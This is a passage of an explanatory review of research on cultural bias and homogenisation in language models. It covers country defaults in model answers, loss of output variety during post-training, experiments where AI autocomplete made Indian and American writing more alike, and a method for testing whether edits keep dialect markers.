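Some of these falls may be smaller than they look. The formula divides by ln *n*, so a model that names more countries can get a lower score even if its answers have become more varied. Multiplying the score by ln *n* and taking the exponential undoes this and gives the number of equally common countries that would produce the same spread. For Llama-3.1-8B, that number drops from about 39 to 30, so its answers became more concentrated. For Gemma-2-27B, it rises from about 29 to 40, although its normalised entropy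 fell. Studies that use normalised entropy should also report this number.

The country counts are easier to interpret. Averaged over the eight pairs, references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 and those to the United States from 299 to 343, while references to India fell from 146 to 92. References to China fell in most model families but rose sharply in the Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned China 32 times before post-training and 310 times afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that post-training overrides a model's origins.

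It fits better with *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical preferences in seven families of open-weight models. In six, post-training moved the outputs towards the developer's country or region, and the base models were often much more neutral. Geopolitical preferences differ from the choice of a country to illustrate wedding customs, but both results suggest that developers' choices after pretraining can strongly affect which places a model favours.

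Base and finished models are hard to compare because a base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. The researchers therefore gave the base models four worked examples, two of which named a country, and discarded answers that just copied those countries. On average, the base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the finished models. As a check, the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the base models' prompt. The counts changed somewhat, but Japan, the United States and India still stood out, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is still unknown whether post-training has the same effect in Hindi or Hausa.

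### What a forced choice can show

"Choose yourself the place" is a request for an example. A teacher illustrating tea ceremonies or work culture might well pick Japan because it is well documented and students find it interesting, without supposing that anyone in the class was Japanese. CROQ therefore shows which cultures a model brings up most readily, but not that the model would assume Anita was going to a wedding in Kyoto.

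CROQ also has no human comparison. If people from many countries answered the same questions under the same instruction, they might favour Japan too, and the models' preference would look less strange. Pawar and colleagues' experiment on names offers some support for CROQ. Japanese and Indian culture came up most often when the user gave no name, even though nobody had told the models to pick a place.

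The models are also getting old. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and this version of Command R date from 2024, and several of the eight were small and cheap even when new. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the before-and-after comparison are about as old. Current models may favour different countries, so it is safer for a developer to run the questions again than to assume that Japan still leads.

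### Questions with factual answers

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, avoided the forced choice by asking about laws, dates and measures. Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the tax year ends. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the right answers for 49 locales (a locale is a country paired with one of its languages). The language of each question was the only clue to the country, and the 32 models received no other instructions. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these results are more recent than most of CROQ's.

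An American answer to a question in another language is not always a mistake. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia, according to the dataset, and also 21 in the United States. The researchers allowed for such coincidences by calculating

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

where $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of replies that include the American answer and $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that would include it if each locale's answer were equally likely. Averaged over the models and the 11 languages other than English, the first was 50% and the second 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

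Behind that average are errors of very different seriousness:

- In 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model that received a question in French about when the constitution was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.
- In 17.5%, the local answer was there but the American one appeared beside it. A Korean speaker who asked for a dialling code got the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan.
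- In 8.7%, the model chose an answer that was right in the United States and in some of the countries that share the language, but not in others. The Spanish reply "911" works in Mexico, while Spain uses 112.
- In 1.4%, the reply used the United States as a point of comparison.

The second kind is the most common and the least harmful. The question was ambiguous and some Korean speakers live in Los Angeles, so a list of codes may even be the best reply, although it is still fair to ask why the list nearly always includes the United States. The first kind could leave someone with a wrong answer and no sign that anything was missing, so test reports should list it separately.

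Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. Relative to an even spread across countries, the models' Spanish answers over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Their English answers under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Countries with larger populations tended to be better covered, but with diminishing returns. Having ten times as many speakers was associated with a gain of 0.19 on a scale where 1 means an even share. Population accounted for 41% of the variation in coverage.

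An even share is a debatable target here, because far more Spanish speakers live in Mexico than in Honduras, and a model that must give a single answer will help more people with the Mexican one. The Honduran user still gets the wrong phone number, but naming the country in the reply ("In Mexico, call 911") would at least let that user notice.

### A different default for each kind of question

LocQA found much less bias toward American answers on questions about leisure and culture (0.07) than on questions about the state or language (roughly 0.23 to 0.30). This makes CROQ's result less surprising, because a model can default to the United States when asked about government and still give Japanese examples when asked about festivals.

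In the CAPRI experiments, Miao and colleagues found that when the conversation contained no cultural cues, one of the larger Qwen models guessed that the user was American 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which few Americans would choose. Asking a model where it thinks the user lives is therefore a poor way to predict what it will write.

The size of the measured bias also depends on the test format. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how far models favour the norms of English-speaking countries when they have no information about the user. In multiple-choice questions, the gap between those countries and others was 7.9 percentage points for a Llama model, 11.2 for a Qwen model and slightly negative for a Gemma model. When the models wrote freely, the gap was between 21.8 and 26.3 points, most of which a multiple-choice test would have missed. Naming the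 country reduced the gap in free writing to between 5.8 and 7.3 points. This is an instance of the explicit–implicit localisation gap, the difference between what a model gets right when someone names the culture and when the language only hints at it.

For a developer, this means testing the kinds of requests that users make. A travel service could use open cultural questions, while a tax advice service needs factual ones. Both tests should let the model write freely and not tell it to choose a place.

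### Do models just repeat themselves?

Models may have a strong default because finished models give similar answers to everything. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 replies per request from each, and measured the embedding similarity between replies. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same nine-word sentence.

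Those figures look dramatic partly because the researchers compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8.

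A real effect remains, then, but it is two or three times the baseline and not the enormous difference that the original comparison suggested. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, followed by a long tail of sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and others. That resembles CROQ's pattern of a few favourites and many rare mentions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, and neither team had a usable set of human replies. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the repetition belongs to the models. (Whether people's own writing becomes more alike when they use AI is a separate question.)

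Jiang and colleagues leave the causes open. They mention shared sources of data and training on text from other models as possibilities.

### Why post-training might narrow the range

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people who compare replies tend to prefer familiar text, and that training models on these preferences amplifies the tendency. To test the first claim, they used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each reply was in 6,874 pairs that human raters had judged equally correct. The more typical reply tended to be rated more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a reply's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.

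They express the reward for a reply *y* to a request *x* as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the base model gives it, α is the strength of the taste for typical text, and ε is noise. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. Training that maximises this reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its base version, leads to

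$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a question has four equally useful answers, about Japan, the United States, India and Peru, and the base model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The exponential is the same for all four because they are equally useful, so only the power γ matters. If γ is 2, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Japan gains and Peru loses most of its share, although no rater preferred an answer for being about Japan.

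This shows how a mild preference for the familiar could produce a strong default, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation of CROQ's results. First, it predicts that the base models' favourites will gain most. The United States was the clear favourite before post-training, yet its references rose by only 15%, while Japan's more than doubled. These totals cannot rule out the formula, because it applies to one question at a time and Japan may have been the most likely choice on many individual questions. Second, Japan and India began almost level, but Japan ended with nearly four times as many references, and typicality alone gives no obvious reason for such a large gap.

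Preference training also came too late to explain the concentration, at least in the OLMo models. Their references had already become concentrated during supervised fine-tuning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the same model family in more detail in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They generated 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and contested questions of value, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. Two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of training methods, but with different data. The Think version, which imitated reasoning from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards. The Instruct version, which had examples from more sources, was 38% below the base model after that stage and lost a further 23 percentage points when it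 learned from preferences. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

The difference between Think and Instruct suggests that the training data matter as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think version. None of the tasks counted countries, so the study supports CROQ's finding about timing only indirectly.

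Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished models often used more varied wording than the base model while their meanings converged, so a tester who counted different words would have wrongly concluded that variety had improved. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since in tasks with right answers it included mistakes. In story-writing, another model rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A user who asks for one story therefore gets a better one, and the loss is visible only when stories from many users are compared.

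LocQA points to another mechanism. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and finished versions of open-weight models, using the same short examples for both. The finished versions showed more American bias in every model family, but they covered the countries that share a language more evenly. They also gave more answers per question, and this increase had a 0.95 correlation with the rise in American bias. The finished models had learned to offer several options instead of repeating a single typical answer, and the extra option was often the American one.

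Post-training does not always narrow output. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model's output can be more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning examples are the most promising place to look for the source of a cultural default. Developers increasingly generate them with other models, and Olmo 3's Instruct data came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If those models already favoured Japan, their examples could have passed on that bias, which would also help to explain why models from rival companies share it. Nobody has yet tested this for cultural references. A developer could start by running CROQ's country count on the examples before training on them.

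## Testing whether writing help makes cultures sound alike

Counting the countries mentioned in a model's answers shows what the model writes without human editing. People who write with AI help can reject its suggestions, so the patterns in the model's writing may not appear in theirs. Testing whether they do requires an experiment in which people from at least two cultures do the same writing tasks, some with AI help and some without.

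Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran such an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. They recruited them on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept only those who had lived in the same country all their lives. Everyone wrote in English. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, like autocomplete in an email program, and writers could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

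Each person wrote at least 50 words on each of four topics, which the researchers matched to the layers of Hofstede's onion:

- A favourite food, for symbols.
- A favourite celebrity or public figure, for heroes.
- A favourite festival or holiday and how the writer celebrates it, for rituals.
- An email asking the boss for two weeks' leave, for values.

The first three topics invite people to name something from their culture. The email, which is similar to Anita's leave application, does not, so any cultural difference in it has to come from how people address a superior, how they make the request, and which reasons they think they should give.

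The instructions to GPT-4o named the topic but no country. In a trial, the researchers added "Give American suggestions" and saw the same behaviour. Either way, the suggestions were Western until the writer's own words provided an Indian context. Frequent phrases included "food is pizza", "festival is christmas" and, in the emails, "finds you well".

The Indian participants relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53% of the characters in their finished texts came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans.

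### Did Indian and American writing converge?

For each topic, Agarwal and colleagues paired every Indian text with every American one and calculated the embedding similarity. The average was 0.48 for unaided writers and 0.54 for those with suggestions. To judge the size of such a difference, researchers often divide it by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no AI}}}{s}$$

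Here $\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{no AI}}$ are the two averages, and *s* is the standard deviation. The result was 0.44. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts written with AI would be more alike than a random unaided pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

When one model supplies about half of everyone's words, their texts will share phrases, even if the model writes perfect Lucknow office English. This convergence therefore doesn't show that anyone became more Western, so the researchers also compared texts when only one of the two groups had help. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) than they brought American writing to unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). In the terms used earlier, these effects are 56% and 53%.

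Both effects are small, and the researchers don't report testing whether the gap between them could be due to chance. The Indian participants also accepted more of GPT-4o's text, so their writing had more chance to change. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this should count as part of the result, because earlier research suggests that people outside the West tend to trust AI more. That is fair for predicting what autocomplete will do in India, but less helpful for deciding whether the suggestions themselves favour American style. A third group with suggestions designed for Indian users would have helped to settle the second question.

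There is also a statistical problem. The average of 0.48 comes from 2,784 similarity scores, but only 53 people wrote the texts behind them. Each unaided Indian text appears in 29 pairs and each American one in 24, so a single unusual writer can shift dozens of scores. The researchers' significance test treated all the scores as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A better test would treat each writer as one unit:

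1. Shuffle the labels "AI" and "no AI" among the writers within each country.
2. Recalculate the difference between the two averages.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often chance alone produces a gap of 0.06 or more.

The groups also differed in size, and the picture of how Indians write unaided rests on the smallest of them, with 24 people.

### Guessing the writer's country

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. They trained one version on texts written without AI and another on texts written with AI suggestions, and tested each on texts it had not seen. Accuracy was 90.6% without AI and 83.5% with it, so most of the difference between the two groups remained.

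For the emails alone, a classifier identified the writer's culture with 82.9% accuracy when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% when they wrote with them. Always answering "Indian" would have scored 55% on the aided emails, since Indians wrote 36 of the 65.

This is the most striking result in the experiment, because a leave request rarely mentions a dish or a festival that would reveal the writer's culture. The sample was only 118 emails, but a drop of 23 points is still unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers read and coded the texts on food, festivals and public figures but not the emails, so it is unclear whether greetings like "Respected Sir" gave way to "I hope this email finds you well" or whether something else changed.

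Grammar correction by GPT-4o is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the change in the Indians' writing. Agarwal and colleagues ran all the texts through LanguageTool, a program with more than 6,000 grammar rules, after turning off its spelling rules, which would have counted Indian names as mistakes. Errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans. However, a program like this can miss changes that a reader would notice.

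Vocabulary did change, as measured by the number of different words in each text divided by its total number of words. Without suggestions, Indians had a lower ratio than Americans, meaning they repeated words more. With suggestions, the Indians' ratio rose to about the American level, while the Americans' ratio stayed the same. Individual Indian texts therefore became more varied in vocabulary, while the difference between the two countries shrank.

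To show that the changes went deeper than named foods and festivals, the researchers repeated the classification of all the texts using only random parts of each embedding. The classifier still did worse on the aided texts. This is weak evidence, because an embedding usually spreads information about a text's subject across many of its numbers, so a random sample of them can still reflect the subject.

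### Diwali and biryani

The researchers also compared what Indians wrote about the same festival or dish. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and letting off crackers and eating sweets for at least four days. Another, writing with suggestions, described lights and sweets, "traditional Indian breakfast items", new clothes, gifts, and a time of "happiness and warmth". An Indian describing breakfast at home has little reason to call it Indian. The researchers say the aided texts adopted a Western gaze, referring to phrases like this.

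The biryani texts differ in a similar way. One participant, writing without AI, explained that they cook it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serve it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with AI, praised its "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice, and asked readers to name their favourite type. Much of the second text is general enough for a restaurant menu anywhere, and it would be less help than the first to someone cooking the dish.

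These examples make the statistics easier to picture, but they are less clear-cut than the researchers suggest. Agarwal and colleagues write that details such as firecrackers were missing from the aided texts, yet the aided Diwali text mentions fireworks as well as diyas (small oil lamps). They also write that regional kinds of biryani were missing, but the aided text names Hyderabadi biryani. An aided text about Pongal, a Tamil harvest festival, mentions the sun god and kolams (patterns drawn on the ground), and is in places more specific than the unaided text. Different people wrote the two texts in each pair, and people vary in how much detail they use to describe festivals. A fairer check would have people who celebrate Diwali rate all the Diwali texts without knowing which writers had help.

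### Did people change their favourites?

The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three of the 36 Indian participants who received suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't. Christmas was the favourite festival of five participants with suggestions (13.9%) and three without (12.5%). The researchers acknowledge that these differences are too small to support a conclusion.

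For public figures, they report that the share of Indians who chose an Indian fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% with them. But their own list of answers shows that 23 of the 36 people with suggestions chose an Indian, which is 64%. The reported figure appears to come from counting the 16 different Indian names on the list instead of the people who chose them. With this correction, the share went up, even though the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested was Western in all but one case. None of these participants wrote about the first person suggested.

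The claim that Americans benefited more from the suggestions also needs qualifying. Both groups saved a similar share of time, 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and Americans gained more only per accepted suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of their tasks, against 59.4% for Americans. They tested this gap by comparing 100 random samples from each group's tasks, but drawing more samples would make almost any gap look significant. Judging by how much the samples varied, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

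The experiment is therefore good evidence that suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made Indian and American writing more alike, and moderate evidence that the Indians' writing shifted more. It shows no sign that Indians gave up Indian heroes. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so a developer who wants to know whether a current model has the same effect would need to repeat the experiment.

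### Variety in English writing before and after ChatGPT

The India–US experiment covered a single writing session. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for changes over several years. Their three studies cover more than 880,000 texts in total. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026.

The first study used 318,490 stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers gave each text a score for how complex its writing was. For each month from January 2018, they then calculated the variance of the scores:

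$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - \bar{c})^2$$

where $c_i$ is the score of text *i*, $\bar{c}$ is the average score and *N* is the number of texts. If everyone writes at about the same level of complexity, the variance is low.

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. This could have had other causes, so the researchers used a detector to estimate how many texts AI had written each month and tested whether those estimates helped predict later variance. They did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch. Patch was also the only collection where variance dropped suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, so it is doubtful that AI use caused that drop. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the statistical model included data from the previous 20 months, which meant estimating about 40 quantities from about 60 months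 of data.

A controlled test gives firmer evidence. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its syntax and grammar. They report that variance fell by 21 to 50%. Variance is a squared quantity, so a text's typical distance from the average shrank by about 11 to 29%.

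Nine of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text that the researchers highlight fall within the range. Two had smaller reductions in variance, of 16% and 18%. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%, although the change was not statistically significant. Llama 3 also caused the largest reduction, when it rephrased Reddit stories, so the user's instruction seems to matter as well as the model.

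The meaning of the texts hardly changed. In 87% of comparisons, the embedding similarity between the original and the rewritten text was above 0.95. A developer who checks only whether an edit keeps the meaning could easily miss a loss of style on this scale.

### Which personal signals survive rewriting?

In the second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether classifiers could still infer a writer's characteristics after a language model had rewritten the text. They trained the classifiers on original texts by people whose age group, gender, political affiliation, personality, empathy or moral values were known, then tested them on the rewritten versions. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

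The average score fell by about 0.06. It fell from 0.694 to 0.623 for gender and from 0.664 to 0.591 for political affiliation. The largest drop was for age group, from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often misjudged writers as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

The researchers trained the classifiers only on original texts, so some of the signals may have survived in a form the classifiers had not learned. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on texts written with AI.

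The third study looked at particular kinds of words that earlier research had linked to personal traits. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), some of these links weakened and others remained:

| Weakened by rewriting | Remained after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Pronouns and extraversion | Negative-emotion words and neuroticism |
| Friend-related words and loyalty | Religious words and purity |
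| Future-focused words and age | Social words and gender |

(Loyalty and purity are two of the moral values the researchers measured.) The left-hand column mixes large changes with tiny ones. The correlation between future-focused words and age shrank by more than half, from −0.09 to −0.04, but the correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. Sourati and colleagues count that second link as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, which is a poor reason to say that rewriting erased it. All these correlations were weak even before rewriting.

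The traits did not include nationality, region or first language. The studies show that rewriting makes English texts more uniform and weakens some signals of personal traits, but they don't show whether it affects Indian, Nigerian or Scottish writers more than others. The three models in the rewriting test date from 2024 or earlier.

Three members of the team, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, make the cultural argument in a separate review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025). They describe a loop in which training text over-represents some cultures, models favour the most common patterns in that text, people pick up those patterns, and their writing becomes training text for later models. In their view, the loop leads towards the habits of English-speaking and better-off people in richer countries, not towards a neutral middle.

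Each step is plausible, and the India–US experiment supports the idea that people adopt a model's patterns, at least while they are using it. The full loop is harder to establish because observing it would take several generations of models, and neither the experiment nor the three studies did so.

### Pooling 19 studies

Single experiments can mislead, so it helps to combine them. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, did this with 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people who created something with or without AI. A later conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334. If scores for sameness follow a bell curve, a score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time.

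The effect was larger when people came up with ideas for a defined problem than in very open tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the examples of improving public transport and listing uses for a paperclip. The researchers also found a small effect in published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. Both findings rest on only a few studies.

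De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that none of this means AI makes individuals less creative. The Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), for example, describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories. Readers rated the stories 8.1% more novel when the writers could get up to five ideas from AI. Those stories were also more like one another, much as Karouzos and colleagues found with stories that models wrote alone.

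### Sameness and culture are different measurements

A writing tool can make Indian texts more alike without making them less Indian. Suppose ten clerks in Lucknow open their letters in five different ways, then all adopt a tool that opens every letter with "Respected Sir". The letters would count as homogenised on a test of sameness, but they would still follow Indian conventions. If the tool instead gave one clerk a casual Californian style and another a formal Victorian one, the letters would become more varied but less Indian.

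Only tests that compare cultural groups or examine cultural content can detect a loss of culture:

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (Agarwal and colleagues) | Whether two cultures converge | Any shared tool would raise it |
| Similarity when only one group has AI (Agarwal and colleagues) | Which culture moves further | Indians used the tool more |
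| Guessing the writer's country (Agarwal and colleagues) | How much of the difference remains | Does not identify the lost features |
| Reading texts on Diwali and biryani (Agarwal and colleagues) | Which cultural details appear | Few examples, by different writers |
| Variance in complexity (Sourati and colleagues) | Sameness only | Ignores where writers come from |
| Guessing age, gender and other traits (Sourati and colleagues) | Personal signals, not culture | Classifiers saw only original texts in training |
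| Average of 19 studies (de Rooij and Biskjaer) | Sameness only | Mixes different tasks and measures |

Nearly all the evidence on culture comes from a single experiment. There is broader evidence on whether AI makes writing more alike in general, but writers who cite it to show that AI is erasing cultures claim more than it supports.

### The case that culture is resilient

Some researchers, including Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, think that fears of a single global style are exaggerated. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, summarises his view that some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, have fallen as the world has globalised, but new small cultures have kept appearing.

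This view rests on a general theory of how culture spreads. Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, argues that people reconstruct culture each time more than they copy it from one another, and that their habits of thought and their situation change it as they do. Acerbi adds that people are wary learners who often disregard what others do. On this account, Anita could read many breezy emails and still write to Mr Sharma as she always has.

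This theory is hard to apply to autocomplete, because pressing Tab inserts the model's words unchanged. It applies better to what people later write without help. De Rooij and Biskjaer's evidence about that later writing is thin, but it suggests that some of the sameness persists.

In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) questions whether sameness is a problem at all. Shalizi accepts that AI produces formulaic text but points out that human culture is fairly formulaic too, "and that is OK". People pass on traditions through formulas such as "Respected Sir". Shalizi's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats every drop in variety as a loss, but it is less reassuring for Anita if the formulas in her suggestions belong to somebody else's tradition.

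Others expect the outcome to depend on what happens next. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI has a homogenising effect but regards it as the first stage of a more complex process. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, used a simulation to study when reliance on AI might reduce cultural variation enough to slow innovation. They distinguish between using AI to complement one's own work and using it as a substitute. Anita uses it as a complement when she asks for a spelling check, and as a substitute when she has the model write her whole letter. Both works are theoretical, so researchers can use them to decide what to look for, but not as evidence of what is happening.

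Another argument is that people react against prose that sounds like a machine. 刘 reports that a growing number of people deliberately avoid typical AI words and sentence patterns, but gives no figures. According to a summary of Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression*, some researchers have identified writers who keep distinctive styles. Even if this reaction is common, it may not protect cultural conventions, because someone who deletes "I hope this email finds you well" for sounding like ChatGPT will not necessarily write "Respected Sir" instead.

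The India–US experiment partly supports both sides. Indian participants ignored most of the Western celebrities and festivals that GPT-4o suggested, as Acerbi's account of wary learners would predict. But their emails still became hard to tell from American ones. People may defend the parts of their culture they notice, such as a favourite actor, more readily than parts they rarely think about, such as how to ask a boss for leave, though nobody has tested this directly.

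Evidence from outside the laboratory is growing, but most of it is about whether writing is becoming more alike. Besides the changes on Reddit, on Patch and in computer science abstracts, 刘 describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which became more similar in content and style after ChatGPT's release. Lee describes a study by Juzek (2026) of news articles in 34 languages, which found that the 20 words AI favours most had become more common in 26 of them, with an average increase of 15.1%. This extends the evidence well beyond English, but a few fashionable words can spread through a language without changing how its speakers show respect or refuse an invitation.

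None of these field studies followed two cultures over time to see whether they converged. One could compare letters to the editor in Indian and British newspapers from before and after 2022. If the two sets converged faster after 2022 and distinctively Indian phrases became rarer, that would support the fear that writing help makes cultures sound alike. If the letters stayed as different as before, even though Indian writers used AI as much as everyone else, that would support Acerbi's side, which currently lacks field evidence.

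## Checking that an edit keeps the writer's own conventions

An edit is easier to test than autocomplete suggestions, because there is a draft to compare it with. A basic test has five steps:

1. List the variety's markers with people who speak it, and note what each marker does.
2. Collect drafts that contain those markers and give them to the model with ordinary requests, such as "polish this".
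3. Count the markers that survive.
4. Check separately that the meaning survives.
5. Ask speakers to read each draft beside its edited version.

A human editor should also edit some of the drafts for comparison, because even careful editors change some wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people revising their own essays made modest, targeted changes to the vocabulary. GPT-5 mini's revisions shifted it nearly three times as far.

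### Listing markers and what they do

A list of markers should cover grammar and terms of address as well as unusual words. The annotation guide for Indian English in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) includes loanwords such as *dupatta* (a long scarf) and English words with a local meaning, such as "shuttler" for a badminton player. It also includes terms of address that follow a name, as in "Rakesh sir", and grammatical habits.

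Each entry needs to record what a form does as well as the form itself. *Abeg na! we write so our comments can be posted!* reports that in Nigerian English "abeg" can soften a request or add emphasis, and "sef" can emphasise a point, add to it or dismiss it. Buregeya and Otiso point out in *KINDLY as a polite request mitigator and more in Kenyan English usage* that "kindly" is common as a softener in Kenyan English but rare in standard English worldwide. The obvious replacement, "please", also varies in function. Murphy and De Felice compared 675 requests from British workplace emails with 675 from American ones and concluded that "please" is a conventional courtesy in British English but signals an unequal relationship in American English.

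Separating a writer's conventions from mistakes is harder. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) discusses an essay with features typical of Hindi-speaking learners. The phrase "most of learners searches" contains errors that the writer would probably want to fix. The writer also often opens sentences with "As we know", which presents a claim as shared knowledge and may reflect how some South Asian schools teach essays. Minimal grammar correction fixed the errors and kept much of the sentence structure, while a heavier edit also removed some of the "As we know" openings.

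An outsider could easily put that phrase on the wrong list, so speakers should decide where it belongs. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) offers a good precedent. Three speakers of African American English checked ten grammatical rules on more than 2,500 pairs of sentences and, by majority vote, found each rule at least 91.4% accurate.

No list of conventions is complete, so a tester can also check the text as a whole. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, used classifiers to identify academic writers' native-language backgrounds from their abstracts. The classifiers did worse after language models rewrote the abstracts. Such a drop shows that the rewriting removed something, even if the tester hadn't listed it.

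### Scoring the edit

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, propose one score for markers and another for meaning. The Identity Erasure Rate (IER) is the share of a draft's markers that the edit removes:

$$\text{IER} = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{output}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

where $M_{\text{original}}$ is the number of markers in the draft and $M_{\text{output}}$ the number in the edited version. "Kindly do the needful and revert back" has three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If only "revert back" survives, the rate is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. A draft with no markers has no rate, because the formula would divide by zero.

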